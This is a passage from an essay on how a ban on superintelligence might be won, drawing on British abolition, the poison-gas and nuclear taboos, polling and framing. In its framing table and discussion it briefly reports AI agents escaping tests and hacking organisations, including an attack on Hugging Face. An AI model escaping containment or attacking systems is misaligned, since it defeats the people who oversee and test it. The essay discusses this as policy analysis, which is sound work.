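Slavery did not decline once planters could no longer import people, though many abolitionists had expected it to. In 1823 abolitionists began a second campaign, to free the slaves in Britain's colonies. The government responded with rules for kinder treatment, which the planters mostly ignored. After a slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of people and burned Methodist and Baptist chapels, which disgusted Dissenters in Britain.

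The Reform Act of 1832 then gave the vote to many of those Dissenters. Anti-slavery societies asked candidates to pledge support for emancipation and published lists of who had pledged and who had not. Between 140 and 200 of the pledged candidates won seats. The new Parliament was still slow to act. In May 1833 the societies delivered 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in the country, and more than three hundred delegates marched to Downing Street.

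Parliament passed emancipation in 1833 with two large concessions to slave owners. They received £20 million in compensation, and the people they had enslaved had to keep working for them as "apprentices" for several years. Abolitionists campaigned again in 1837–38, arguing that the country had paid for freedom and not received it. A motion to end apprenticeship immediately failed in the Commons, but it won 215 of 484 votes even though the leaders of both parties opposed it. After another round of petitions the government gave in, and apprenticeship ended in August 1838.

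Some MPs had financial as well as moral reasons to vote for emancipation. Ablan (2024) found that members whose constituents owned slaves in colonies with revolts were more likely to support it, and estimated that this accounted for between 37 and 43 votes. Revolts destroyed property and made slaves a worse investment, so owners had more reason to accept the £20 million in compensation. If Ablan is right, enslaved people in the Caribbean changed votes in Parliament by making slavery less profitable, and compensation won the support of some owners whom petitions had not persuaded.

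### The saintly logroll

Kaufmann and Pape use the term "saintly logroll" for a bargain in which politicians adopt a moral faction's costly programme because they need its support, or the respectability that comes with it, to hold power. In an ordinary logroll, two groups agree to vote for each other's favourite measures. The Saints could not trade votes this way because their religion forbade them to compromise on slavery, and they agreed on little else, so they had no other votes to offer.

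The bargain began with reformers who believed that their own society was corrupt. Dissenters could not attend the English universities or hold many public offices, and had to pay tithes to a Church of England that owned two slave plantations in Barbados. They saw the planters, the bishops and the aristocracy as parts of one corrupt system, and many feared that God would punish the whole nation for it. Kaufmann and Pape think they accepted the cost of suppression because they believed Britain was heading for ruin, which made the price of sugar matter less to them. Some conservatives at the time argued that the country was already just and so had good reason to protect its strength.

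In *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012), the historian Richard Huzzey finds that Britons acted because they felt complicit as a nation, and thinks that scholars may have overemphasized compassion across borders. Complicity explains the abolition of British slavery better than it explains the patrols against Brazilian and Spanish slavers, although Britons who bought Cuban or Brazilian sugar could feel responsible for that trade too.

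The main parties must also be so evenly matched that a small group can decide which of them governs. In the elections between 1835 and 1857, the gap between their vote shares ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points. Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate after 1832, although their three largest denominations made up only about 6 per cent of adults. Most adults could not vote, but the prosperous tradesmen who filled Dissenting chapels often could. A modern movement lacks this advantage because 6 per cent of adults now have roughly 6 per cent of the votes.

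Finally, the group must be able to take its support elsewhere. The British evidence is weakest here, because Dissenters voted for the Whigs by margins of 70–30 to 97–3 in the places where historians can identify their votes. The Wesleyan Methodists, about 8 per cent of the electorate, were an important exception. They usually preferred conservative candidates, but in the early 1830s they voted mainly on slavery.

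The best evidence that the threat was real comes from 1841. Viscount Melbourne's Whig government wanted to cut the extra duty on foreign sugar, which would have made sugar cheaper but increased the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil. Most abolitionists favoured free trade, yet they opposed the measure. When Robert Peel, the Conservative leader, took their side, thirty-three Whig MPs deserted and the government fell. Peel's party had its own reasons to oppose Melbourne, since it relied on landowners who feared that duties on grain would go next. But the Conservatives could not have brought Melbourne down alone, and the Whigs who joined them gave up power to keep the sugar duty high.

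The abolitionists lost the same fight in 1846, when a large popular movement for free trade opposed them and Parliament voted to equalise the sugar duties. Their influence depended on facing no equally determined opposition. The people who gained from foreign slavery had little influence on British elections, but almost everyone in Britain bought sugar and so had an interest in lower duties.

### The vote of 1850

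In 1850 the patrols off West Africa seemed to be failing, because traders were still shipping tens of thousands of people a year. The MP William Hutt proposed withdrawing the squadron, but the Commons rejected his motion by 232 to 154. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the result to the power of Dissenting voters, together with habit and national pride, since the Foreign Office had had a Slave Trade Department for almost thirty years.

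*The Long Campaign* (2025), by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, examines the votes on ending the patrols. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), it found that MPs supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. That post, by an economist who usually looks for interests behind political decisions, accepts the finding.

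This is good evidence against the theory that Britain kept up the patrols for profit. It counts less clearly against the logroll, since an MP with strong anti-slavery principles might have held his seat because Dissenters chose a candidate who shared theirs. The 1850 vote was also a test of party loyalty. Lord John Russell, the prime minister, had warned Liberal MPs that the government would resign if Hutt won, and History Reclaimed, a group of British historians, describes the party as evenly split over the patrols. Some of the 232 probably voted to keep Russell in office. Individual motives were mixed too. In a thesis on Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, McGregor finds moral duty and humanitarian feeling alongside a wish to advance British power.

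Kaufmann and Pape admit that they built their theory from the British case and so cannot test it there. American Prohibition is one test from outside their article. The Anti-Saloon League, founded in the 1890s, backed any candidate of either party who would vote against alcohol, whether or not the candidate drank. By deciding close elections, it helped win a constitutional amendment in 1919. The tactic worked much as the theory predicts, but the ban was repealed in 1933 because too many Americans wanted to drink and the League lost its power to intimidate once public opinion had turned. This suggests that a committed minority can get a ban enacted but needs wider agreement to keep it.

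### Help from abroad

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) is the standard account of how campaigners in different countries help one another. It describes a "boomerang" in which activists ignored by their own government turn to allies abroad, who get other governments and international organisations to put pressure on that government. It treats the movement against slavery as an early example.

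Kaufmann and Pape found that the British movement got almost no help from abolitionists abroad. American Quakers distributed an early book and helped to start the petitions, but British Dissenters did the rest. Contact with French abolitionists hurt the British movement by making it look revolutionary, and Kaufmann and Pape think it took more than ten years to recover. In the 1840s, British abolitionists sent money to France while French newspapers were accusing Britain of using the slave trade as an excuse to control the seas, and French abolitionists had to distance themselves from the British.

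The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Keck and Sikkink were mainly interested in British influence on the United States. Their "boomerang" depends on a stronger outsider putting pressure on the target country, and no country could put that kind of pressure on Britain. No country can put it on the United States today either. Foreign campaigners may be able to influence the governments of smaller countries, but an American movement that appears to be foreign, or to help China, would probably suffer for it, as Wilberforce did.

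### Whether abolition was bound to come

The details of British politics would matter much less if slavery was going to end anyway. The best-known argument that it was comes from Eric Williams, whose *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) held that Britain abandoned the trade once it no longer paid. James Walvin reports in History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* that a general consensus has formed around economic explanations in this century. But Kaufmann and Pape say Williams's claim that the sugar islands were declining has been discredited. The figures support them, at least for 1807. Sugar production had reached a record in 1805, and Britain's share of both sugar and the slave trade was rising.

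Brown goes further and argues that the outcome depended on events that could have gone differently. Before the 1770s, too many people in the British Empire benefited from slavery for anyone powerful to raise the subject. Then the American Revolution split the political elite. Americans blamed British merchants for the slave trade, Britons blamed American planters for slavery, and each side found its accusation useful. In Brown's view, this made slavery a political issue but did not cause the movement. Nearly every abolitionist also had some other purpose. Quakers wanted to purify their own community, and the young Clarkson wanted to become famous.

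It is harder to tell how unlikely Brown thinks abolition was. Brown told 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on socially useful careers, that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely". In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown declines to call the result unlikely and says only that modernisation would not have produced it automatically. Brown's claim there that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force seems too strong. Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, and the enslaved people of Haiti freed themselves by revolution.

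Brown accepts that nobody can rerun the century to settle the matter. The narrower claim, that a lack of profit did not force Britain to end its own slave trade in 1807, has much better support. It is also the claim that matters for AI, because governments would likewise have to restrict AI while it was still profitable.

### Votes for a ban on superintelligence

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think it would save their own lives, so it would not quite be a costly moral action in Kaufmann and Pape's sense. That should make it easier to achieve. But people who doubt the danger would see only the sacrifice, and supporters would have to bring them into a coalition, much as the landowners of 1807 were.

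Kaufmann and Pape name three things that make a saintly logroll more likely:

1. The governing party badly needs support.
2. It would gain legitimacy from the moral cause, without upsetting the balance of power at home.
3. The movement can work with more than one major party.

American elections are close enough for a small bloc of voters to matter. Donald Trump won the popular vote in 2024 by about 1.5 percentage points. The Democrats won the midterms in November 2026, but this is weak evidence that such a bloc exists, since the president's party nearly always loses ground in midterms and voters had many other complaints. A ban would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress.

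Concern about AI crosses party lines in the United States. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against barring states from regulating AI. The Statement on Superintelligence attracted Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. But the main bill for an outright ban comes from Sanders and Casar, who are both on the left. Kaufmann and Pape warn about relying on one party in their discussion of the American anti-abortion movement, which has many committed supporters but belongs so firmly to one party that the other gains nothing by courting it. Casar's narrower bill on recursive self-improvement will show whether any Republicans are willing to join.

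The opposition to a ban on superintelligence is also much stronger than the planters were. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Abolition was an easy concession for the landowners of 1807 because it didn't threaten their wealth or power. A ban on superintelligence would harm some of America's richest companies and the politicians they support.

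In Britain the movement has broad support in Parliament but little power over the government. In September, more than seventy MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking for a ban on superintelligence and an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, fifteen former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, planned to make a similar case in a Commons debate on 26 October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

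The letter supported a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass unless the government gives them time, and the government called Sobel's bill the wrong approach. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024, so it can ignore seventy parliamentarians, especially since about half or more of them could be peers, who have no constituency to lose. But it won those seats with only a third of the vote and has already replaced one prime minister, so it has reasons to look for popular causes.

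A government under pressure may find an easier option than a ban. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator and proportionate rules. Sobel also chairs that committee. The government could adopt these proposals and tell voters that it had acted, much as ministers in 1823 offered slaves better treatment instead of freedom. The Saints refused to settle for that. None of the signatories has yet had to choose between supporting a ban on superintelligence and staying loyal to their party, as the thirty-three Whigs did in 1841.

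Canadian lawmakers are running their own campaign. The Liberals finished three seats short of a majority in April 2025, which would normally let a small group bargain, but several MPs from other parties have since joined them. None of the companies closest to superintelligence is Canadian, so even a successful vote trade in Ottawa would mainly produce a diplomatic ally. Britain has more to restrict, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but only the United States has a share of AI comparable to Britain's share of the slave trade in 1807.

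### Agreeing with a ban and voting for one

Opinion polls show wide agreement with the campaigners. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 per cent wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60 per cent of Britons favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. A Leger poll that summer found that 85 per cent of Canadians wanted their government to regulate AI, a much weaker demand. Campaign groups paid for the American and British polls, and most people had probably given the question little thought beforehand.

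The opinion these figures measure resembles British opinion of slavery in 1760. A logroll requires people who will change their vote, and there is much less evidence that such people exist. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, hardly anyone mentioned AI. More people may do so now, after a year of alarming news and rapid progress. Pollsters can also ask people whether they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports a ban, but respondents can say yes without giving anything up. A better question would ask people to choose between a candidate who shares their view of AI and one who shares their view of taxes or immigration.

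The Dissenters were influential as a minority, so a campaign to ban advanced AI may not need majority support. If even 3 per cent of voters in closely contested states put a ban ahead of every other issue, and candidates knew it, both parties would have to take notice. These voters would need an organisation that could show their strength, as the anti-slavery societies did with their lists of pledged candidates. Opponents could organise too. Workers who depend on data centres, or people who hope AI will cure a relative's illness, might care just as much, and then politicians would risk losing votes whichever side they chose.

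Kaufmann and Pape's account also suggests that such a bloc is unlikely to form around superintelligence alone. The Dissenters opposed slavery as part of a wider programme of domestic reform. The nearest equivalent might combine support for a ban with anger about jobs, children's use of chatbots, data centres and the political power of technology billionaires. That would attract more voters, but many of them might be satisfied with a law that dealt with their own complaint and did not restrict superintelligence.

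### What could take the place of elections in China

China's leaders do not compete for votes, so no bloc can threaten to remove them, but they do worry about losing power. In Britain in 1807, few people could vote, and the landowners in power conceded abolition largely to make their rule look legitimate. The leaders of a one-party state could likewise accept a ban if they came to believe that an unrestrained technology threatened their authority.

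In September 1906 China's Qing court ordered an end to opium within ten years. Officials, students and local reform societies had come to blame the drug for the country's weakness after its defeats by foreign armies, and the dynasty, which was short of legitimacy, took up their cause. Britain agreed to reduce opium exports from India as long as China reduced its own production, and poppy growing fell sharply in many provinces. The dynasty collapsed in 1911–12, and within a few years warlords were encouraging farmers to plant opium again to pay for their armies.

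China's present government has also shown that it will damage a profitable industry for political reasons. In July 2021 it banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a very large industry almost overnight. The government could act this quickly because no party had to win an election first, but it can reverse itself just as fast, which is a risk for anyone relying on a Chinese promise. In late 2022 it abandoned its strict Covid controls within weeks, after protests and growing economic damage.

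Scientists are the most likely to persuade China's leadership. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has signed joint statements with Western researchers about the danger of losing control of AI. Security officials might become allies if they thought a superintelligent system would not obey the Communist Party. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping has said AI will "always remain under human control". This could be a commitment to restrain the technology or simply confidence that China can manage it. The same article quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissing an American executive's warnings as "fearmongering". Yao and others can advise the leadership but cannot punish it for ignoring them, and they would be in a difficult position if it decided their warnings served the United States.

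## What makes a practice morally intolerable

In 1788, a year after abolitionists founded their London committee, Parliament passed Sir William Dolben's Act to make slave ships less deadly. The Act limited how many captives a ship could carry for its size and required a surgeon on board. This gave some reason for satisfaction to people who objected to the trade because so many captives died at sea, but not to those who thought it wrong to buy and sell human beings even if they all survived the voyage.

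When people think a practice is risky, they weigh the danger against the benefits and accept it once it is safe enough, as most people accept flying. When they think it is wrong, making it safer does not remove their objection, although they may still tolerate it, as most Britons tolerated slavery in 1760. A practice is unthinkable when nobody in government raises it as an option. No government today would consider reviving the slave trade to fill a labour shortage, and an official who proposed it would lose their job.

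Most objections to superintelligence are still about risk. Even the Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for ending the prohibition it calls for, and it is hard to imagine an abolitionist petition doing the same for the slave trade. Companies can also answer objections about risk more easily, by announcing better safeguards.

### Victims and culprits

In *Activists Beyond Borders*, Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns across borders do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially if a short and clear causal chain leads to someone responsible. Campaigns against unequal legal rights also do well. Activists held the World Bank responsible for the harm caused by projects it funded directly, but had more trouble blaming the International Monetary Fund for food riots, because the chain from a loan's conditions to a hungry person was longer and harder to see.

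Psychologists have tested a small part of this idea. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in a survey and then asked them to donate to hunger relief in Africa. People who read about one hungry girl gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about millions gave $1.14. But a larger replication published in 2023 found no such effect. Keck and Sikkink's claim therefore depends mostly on the history of campaigns, which differed in many other ways too.

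### The slave ship and the sugar bowl

The abolitionists' best-known image fits the claim closely. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Plan and Sections of a Slave Ship*, campaigners in Plymouth published a plan of the Liverpool ship Brookes in late 1788, and the London committee redrew it and sent it to MPs. Understanding Slavery's *Description of a slave ship, c.1788* gives the print run as more than 7,000. The London version shows 482 people lying in rows, each in a space 16 inches wide. The ship's measurements came from a naval officer the government had sent to Liverpool, so the trade's defenders could not easily dispute them. The Brookes had earlier carried more than 600 people, but Dolben's Act limited it to 454, so the print showed MPs roughly what a slave ship would look like after their own reform.

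Thomas Clarkson wrote that the print of the slave ship Brooks made "an instantaneous impression of horror upon all who saw it" (quoted in the People's Graphic Design Archive's *Description of a Slave Ship*). The historian Marcus Rediker, quoted in SIUE's *Slave Ship Brooks*, ranks such images among the most effective propaganda of any social movement. Clarkson was not a neutral judge, however. The Commons still rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88 in April 1791, more than two years after the print appeared.

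The people in the print have no faces or names. Readers learned about individual captives from survivors, above all Olaudah Equiano, whose 1789 autobiography described the stench of the hold and the cries of the people in it. The book went through nine editions in his lifetime. It persuaded readers partly because Equiano had been there, so opponents disputed that he had. In 1792 two London newspapers alleged that he came from the Danish West Indies, not Africa. Historians have since found two documents that give his birthplace as Carolina, and they still disagree about which account is true.

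The sugar boycott connected slavery to what people bought for their own homes. In a 1791 pamphlet, William Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving it up for 21 months. His arithmetic was doubtful, since planters could sell their sugar elsewhere. But Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people stopped buying West Indian sugar, including many women, who could not vote. Boycotters had to act on their conviction every time they drank tea, which is better evidence of commitment than signing a petition. A similar boycott of chatbots would be awkward for campaigners who want to ban only superintelligence, which nobody sells yet.

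### How gas came to seem worse than shells

Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the stigma against poison gas owed more to politics and luck than to anything in the weapon itself. Gas was not obviously crueller than other weapons. During the First World War, Germany defended chlorine as no worse than blowing soldiers to pieces. The American senator David Reed later complained that the Geneva Protocol would force his country to bayonet or machine-gun enemies it could have blinded for an hour. Soldiers could also protect themselves against gas more easily than against most other new weapons.

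In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, although nobody had yet developed any. The delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders rather than shells, and both sides later fired gas shells. After the war, chemical companies in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of gas to win protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments did the same to avoid closure. Their claims frightened the public into wanting a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the US secretary of state pushed through a complete prohibition, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. Delegates accepted the prohibition as a restatement of the old rule, and it became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

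The revulsion at gas also drew on an older revulsion at poison, whose origin scholars dispute. *Poison Weapons Taboo* explains that Michael Mandelbaum suggested humans evolved an aversion to toxic substances, whereas Price thinks rulers wanted to exclude a weapon they had no defence against. Price's view fits the later history better. When Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, it argued that Ethiopians were not civilised, but an inborn aversion to poison should not depend on who the victims are.

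The stigma against gas grew stronger over time. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s but did not admit it until the last year of the war, and even then said it supported the general rule against its use. Price adds in *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, from the history programme BackStory, that people never got used to images of civilians choking on gas as they did to images of bombed cities.

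This history is encouraging for AI campaigners in one respect, since a ban that seemed pointless in 1899 gave later diplomats something to restore. But nobody planned the sequence, and it included a war in which gas killed roughly 90,000 people. AI executives who describe their own products as dangerous, whether from conviction or to impress investors, may be repeating the chemical lobby's mistake and helping the people who want to ban those products.

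### The nuclear taboo

Most Americans supported the bombing of Hiroshima, and in the 1950s the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected smaller nuclear weapons to become conventional. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) describes how using nuclear weapons instead became "practically unthinkable". A worldwide protest movement, governments without nuclear weapons and the United Nations pressed for this change, while the United States resisted any ban on use. Tannenwald calls the result a taboo because people associate using nuclear weapons with danger and see a bright line beyond which anything might happen.

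Protesters against nuclear tests could name the victims. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, with radioactive ash. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September, and by the following summer more than 30 million Japanese had signed petitions against the bomb.

*Nuclear Shibboleths* describes a long debate between scholars who attribute the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 to fear of retaliation and those who emphasise moral constraint. Price and Tannenwald point out that the United States also held back during the first ten years, when it had little retaliation to fear. They grant that it sometimes had practical reasons, such as a shortage of bombs. Ordinary citizens may feel the taboo less than leaders do. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a war in which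 a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 per cent of the American respondents approved of the strike, even when it would kill two million civilians.

The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons first, but not owning them. Nine states have them and train their forces to use them, and none has joined the 2017 treaty banning possession. A taboo of this kind would be little help against superintelligence, because campaigners believe the danger begins when someone builds it. They would need people to find building it as intolerable as they now find dropping a nuclear bomb.

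### What Syria did to the norm

In August 2013 the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, according to one of the experts in the Carnegie Endowment's *Has the Use of Chemical Weapons Become A New Norm* (2018). It was the first large chemical attack in 25 years. Price's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the norm, since both sides denied responsibility and neither defended the use of gas. Syria then joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and agreed to surrender its stockpile. Shame was not the only reason, since Syria acted under Russian and American pressure and to avoid air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

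President Bashar al-Assad's government kept some of its chemical weapons and used them again. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) cites these attacks, along with assassinations or attempted assassinations by Russia and North Korea, as evidence that the norm is eroding. Price (2019), in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, accepted that Syria's violations were serious but found no general erosion. Price emphasized how other countries reacted and whether institutions kept working. The Institute was more concerned with whether violators were punished. Its case on that point is strong, because Assad stayed in power for eleven years after the Ghouta attack.

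Since Assad's fall in December 2024, the norm against chemical weapons has partly recovered. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, and Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that OPCW inspectors have confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs. The new government had good reason to distance itself from Assad's weapons. But it came to power by winning a civil war, so the recovery is weak evidence on whether stigma can restrain a ruler who thinks he needs a forbidden weapon to survive.

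### Whether AI could acquire the same stigma

People who cite gas and nuclear weapons as precedents for AI seldom spell out the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments have come to see the use of some powerful technologies as intolerable.
2. Political campaigns and accidents of history brought this about, and nothing in the technologies made it inevitable.
3. Campaigners could therefore attach a similar stigma to superintelligence before anyone builds it.
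4. The stigma would stop companies and governments from building superintelligence even when they expected to gain from it.

The history of gas and nuclear weapons supports the first two steps well, but gives less support to the idea of creating a stigma in advance. The Hague conference banned gas shells before they existed, but the public came to dread gas only after seeing what it did. Human cloning is a better precedent, because most people recoiled from the idea of cloning a baby before anyone had tried it. However, few people had much to gain from cloning.

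The last step is the weakest. Governments that refrained from using gas in the Second World War also feared retaliation and had not prepared for gas warfare, so stigma was not all that restrained them. An AI company that held back for moral reasons would fall behind its competitors. Stigma might work better on individuals, because advanced AI depends on a fairly small number of researchers, who care what their friends and colleagues think. If building superintelligence became as disreputable as editing babies did after He Jiankui's announcement, companies would find it harder to hire, although high pay and exciting work would still attract people.

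### The frames that campaigners use

The Statement on Superintelligence mentions dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of dignity to extinction, which helps it attract signatories who disagree about much else. Not all of the main framings of the danger have the kind of victim and wrongdoer Keck and Sikkink describe.

| Frame | Victim | Wrongdoer | Harm people can already see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
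| Extinction | Everyone | AI developers, or the AI itself | None |
| Loss of human control | Everyone, though so far mainly organisations that AI agents have attacked | Developers who cannot contain their systems | Escapes and hacking during tests |
| Human dignity and religion | Humanity, and people whom machines replace | Those who want to replace humans or play God | Lost work, and chatbots in place of friends |
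| Harm to children | Particular children and their parents | Chatbot companies | Suicides that families blame on chatbots |
| Corporate recklessness | The public | Particular companies and executives | Safety failures and broken promises |

Extinction is the gravest of these harms but makes the least compelling story, because it has no victims yet and the developers would die along with everyone else, which makes them look more mistaken than wicked. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Campaigns against gas and nuclear tests grew after people had seen the harm, but Miotti wants a ban before anything comparable has happened. The summer's attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents could escape a test, but the victim was another technology company.

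The victims are much clearer when AI harms children. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. The causal chain in such a case is easy to follow, but these cases lead people to demand safer chatbots. That October, California required companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide, but the law does not address superintelligence.

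Accusing companies of recklessness can also lead to regulation rather than a ban. In the 1970s activists blamed Nestlé for the deaths of babies in poor countries, where mothers often mixed infant formula with dirty water. In 1981 the World Health Assembly responded with a code on how companies could market formula, but formula remained legal everywhere. *Statement* (Aguirre 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute during the UN General Assembly, combines this frame with several others. It accuses AI companies of having lost control of their products and says parents fear for their children's lives. Three of its four demands are for licensing, legal liability (including criminal liability for executives) and the exclusion of unsafe companies from markets. The fourth is for a halt on the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement.

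Objections based on dignity or religion could survive proof that superintelligence was safe. A Vatican document of January 2025, for example, warned that treating AI as a substitute for God would be idolatry. But such objections can fade when a technology makes people happy. Many religious and secular critics condemned in vitro fertilisation as unnatural before the first baby conceived this way was born in 1978. The Catholic Church still opposes it, but people have since had more than ten million children through it, and most people in rich countries regard it as ordinary medicine.

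There is little experimental evidence on which frame persuades people. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This suggests that campaigners can talk about extinction without losing people who care about other things. But the experiments measured worry, not support for a ban, and did not test appeals to dignity or children's safety.

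### Paying for others and protecting oneself

Britons who gave up sugar in 1791 did so for enslaved people they would never meet. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence expect it to protect themselves and their families, so the ban does not need many people willing to make sacrifices for strangers.

A ban on superintelligence needs people to believe a forecast. When slave traders told Parliament that captives were comfortable on the voyage, abolitionists could produce a ship's measurements or a witness, but nobody can measure a superintelligence. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and many may have changed their minds.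 Britons who were in no danger from slavery could still be ashamed of it, but a person who puts the risk from AI near zero has no selfish reason to support a ban.

Moral campaigns have also appealed to self-interest and relied on predictions of harm. Some MPs cared more about the navy's recruits than about Africans, so Clarkson searched ships' crew lists to show that the slave trade killed British sailors at an unusually high rate. Dissenters who expected God to punish the nation were also relying on a prediction. Tannenwald says in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Does the Taboo Against the Use of Nuclear Weapons* that the nuclear taboo reflects "both morality and self-interest". AI campaigners can likewise appeal to people's concern for future generations as well as to their self-interest.

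The campaign against nuclear testing shows that a mostly self-protective movement can help restrict a dangerous technology without stopping its development. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance produced by nuclear tests. Even parents who could not judge a forecast of future cancers could understand this evidence. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, although the scare of the Cuban missile crisis probably mattered at least as much as the campaign. They kept developing weapons through underground tests, but the protest movement shrank once there was less fallout, the danger people could see in their own families.

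### The moral case against a ban

Opponents of a ban can also point to victims. Roughly 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age, and AI might help to save many of them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that preventing AI that could have saved lives "is a form of murder". This accusation has a victim and a culprit, but it also depends on a forecast, because nobody can name the patient whom a delayed cure would have saved. Opponents similarly argue that a ban would prevent economic growth that would have mattered most to the poorest people.

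In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the argument more carefully, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will eventually die, so if superintelligence could give them much longer and healthier lives, even a high chance of catastrophe might be worth accepting. Bostrom reaches this result by counting only the interests of people who already exist. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

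A few people oppose a ban for reasons that have nothing to do with human welfare. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, calls creating "superintelligent mind children" humanity's cosmic duty. The piece admits that people who hold this view have little power. Anyone who doesn't share the belief has no reason to accept a risk for its sake.

Aguirre answers the argument about cures by saying that AI tools under human control could still advance science and medicine. This is a good answer if the ban covers only superintelligence and such tools can do most of the scientific and medical work. It is a weaker defence of a broad ban, such as a strict compute limit or the Sanders–Casar list of forbidden traits, because a broad ban could also stop the general-purpose systems that medical researchers use.

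Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient may accept a dangerous operation, but AI developers would be accepting the danger for eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked. Supporters of a ban can add that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent, and that Bostrom's calculation ignores everyone who might live later. These arguments don't help people who would die during the delay. If each thought only of their own survival, a healthy 30-year-old parent and a patient with a year to live could believe the same forecast and reasonably disagree about whether to delay.

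## What a ban costs and whether substitutes exist

In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade, although they expected to lose exports to Africa as a result. Businesses rarely support a ban that would hurt their own sales. A common view is that governments ban a practice only when it is already losing its value, so nobody powerful has much reason to defend it. The forum post *What does it take to ban a thing?* comes close to this view. It looks at chemical weapons, child labour and ozone-depleting chemicals, and concludes that people who profit from a practice oppose a ban until they have a better way to make money.

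American child labour fits the pattern fairly well. Congress passed a lasting federal law in 1938, during the Great Depression, when adults wanted the jobs that children held. The law exempted many children who worked on farms or for their parents, and families still relied on that work.

If the pattern held everywhere, a ban on advanced AI would have to wait until the industry was in decline. Britain's abolition of the slave trade is the most important test, because historians have argued for eighty years about whether the trade was still profitable.

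### Whether slavery was already failing

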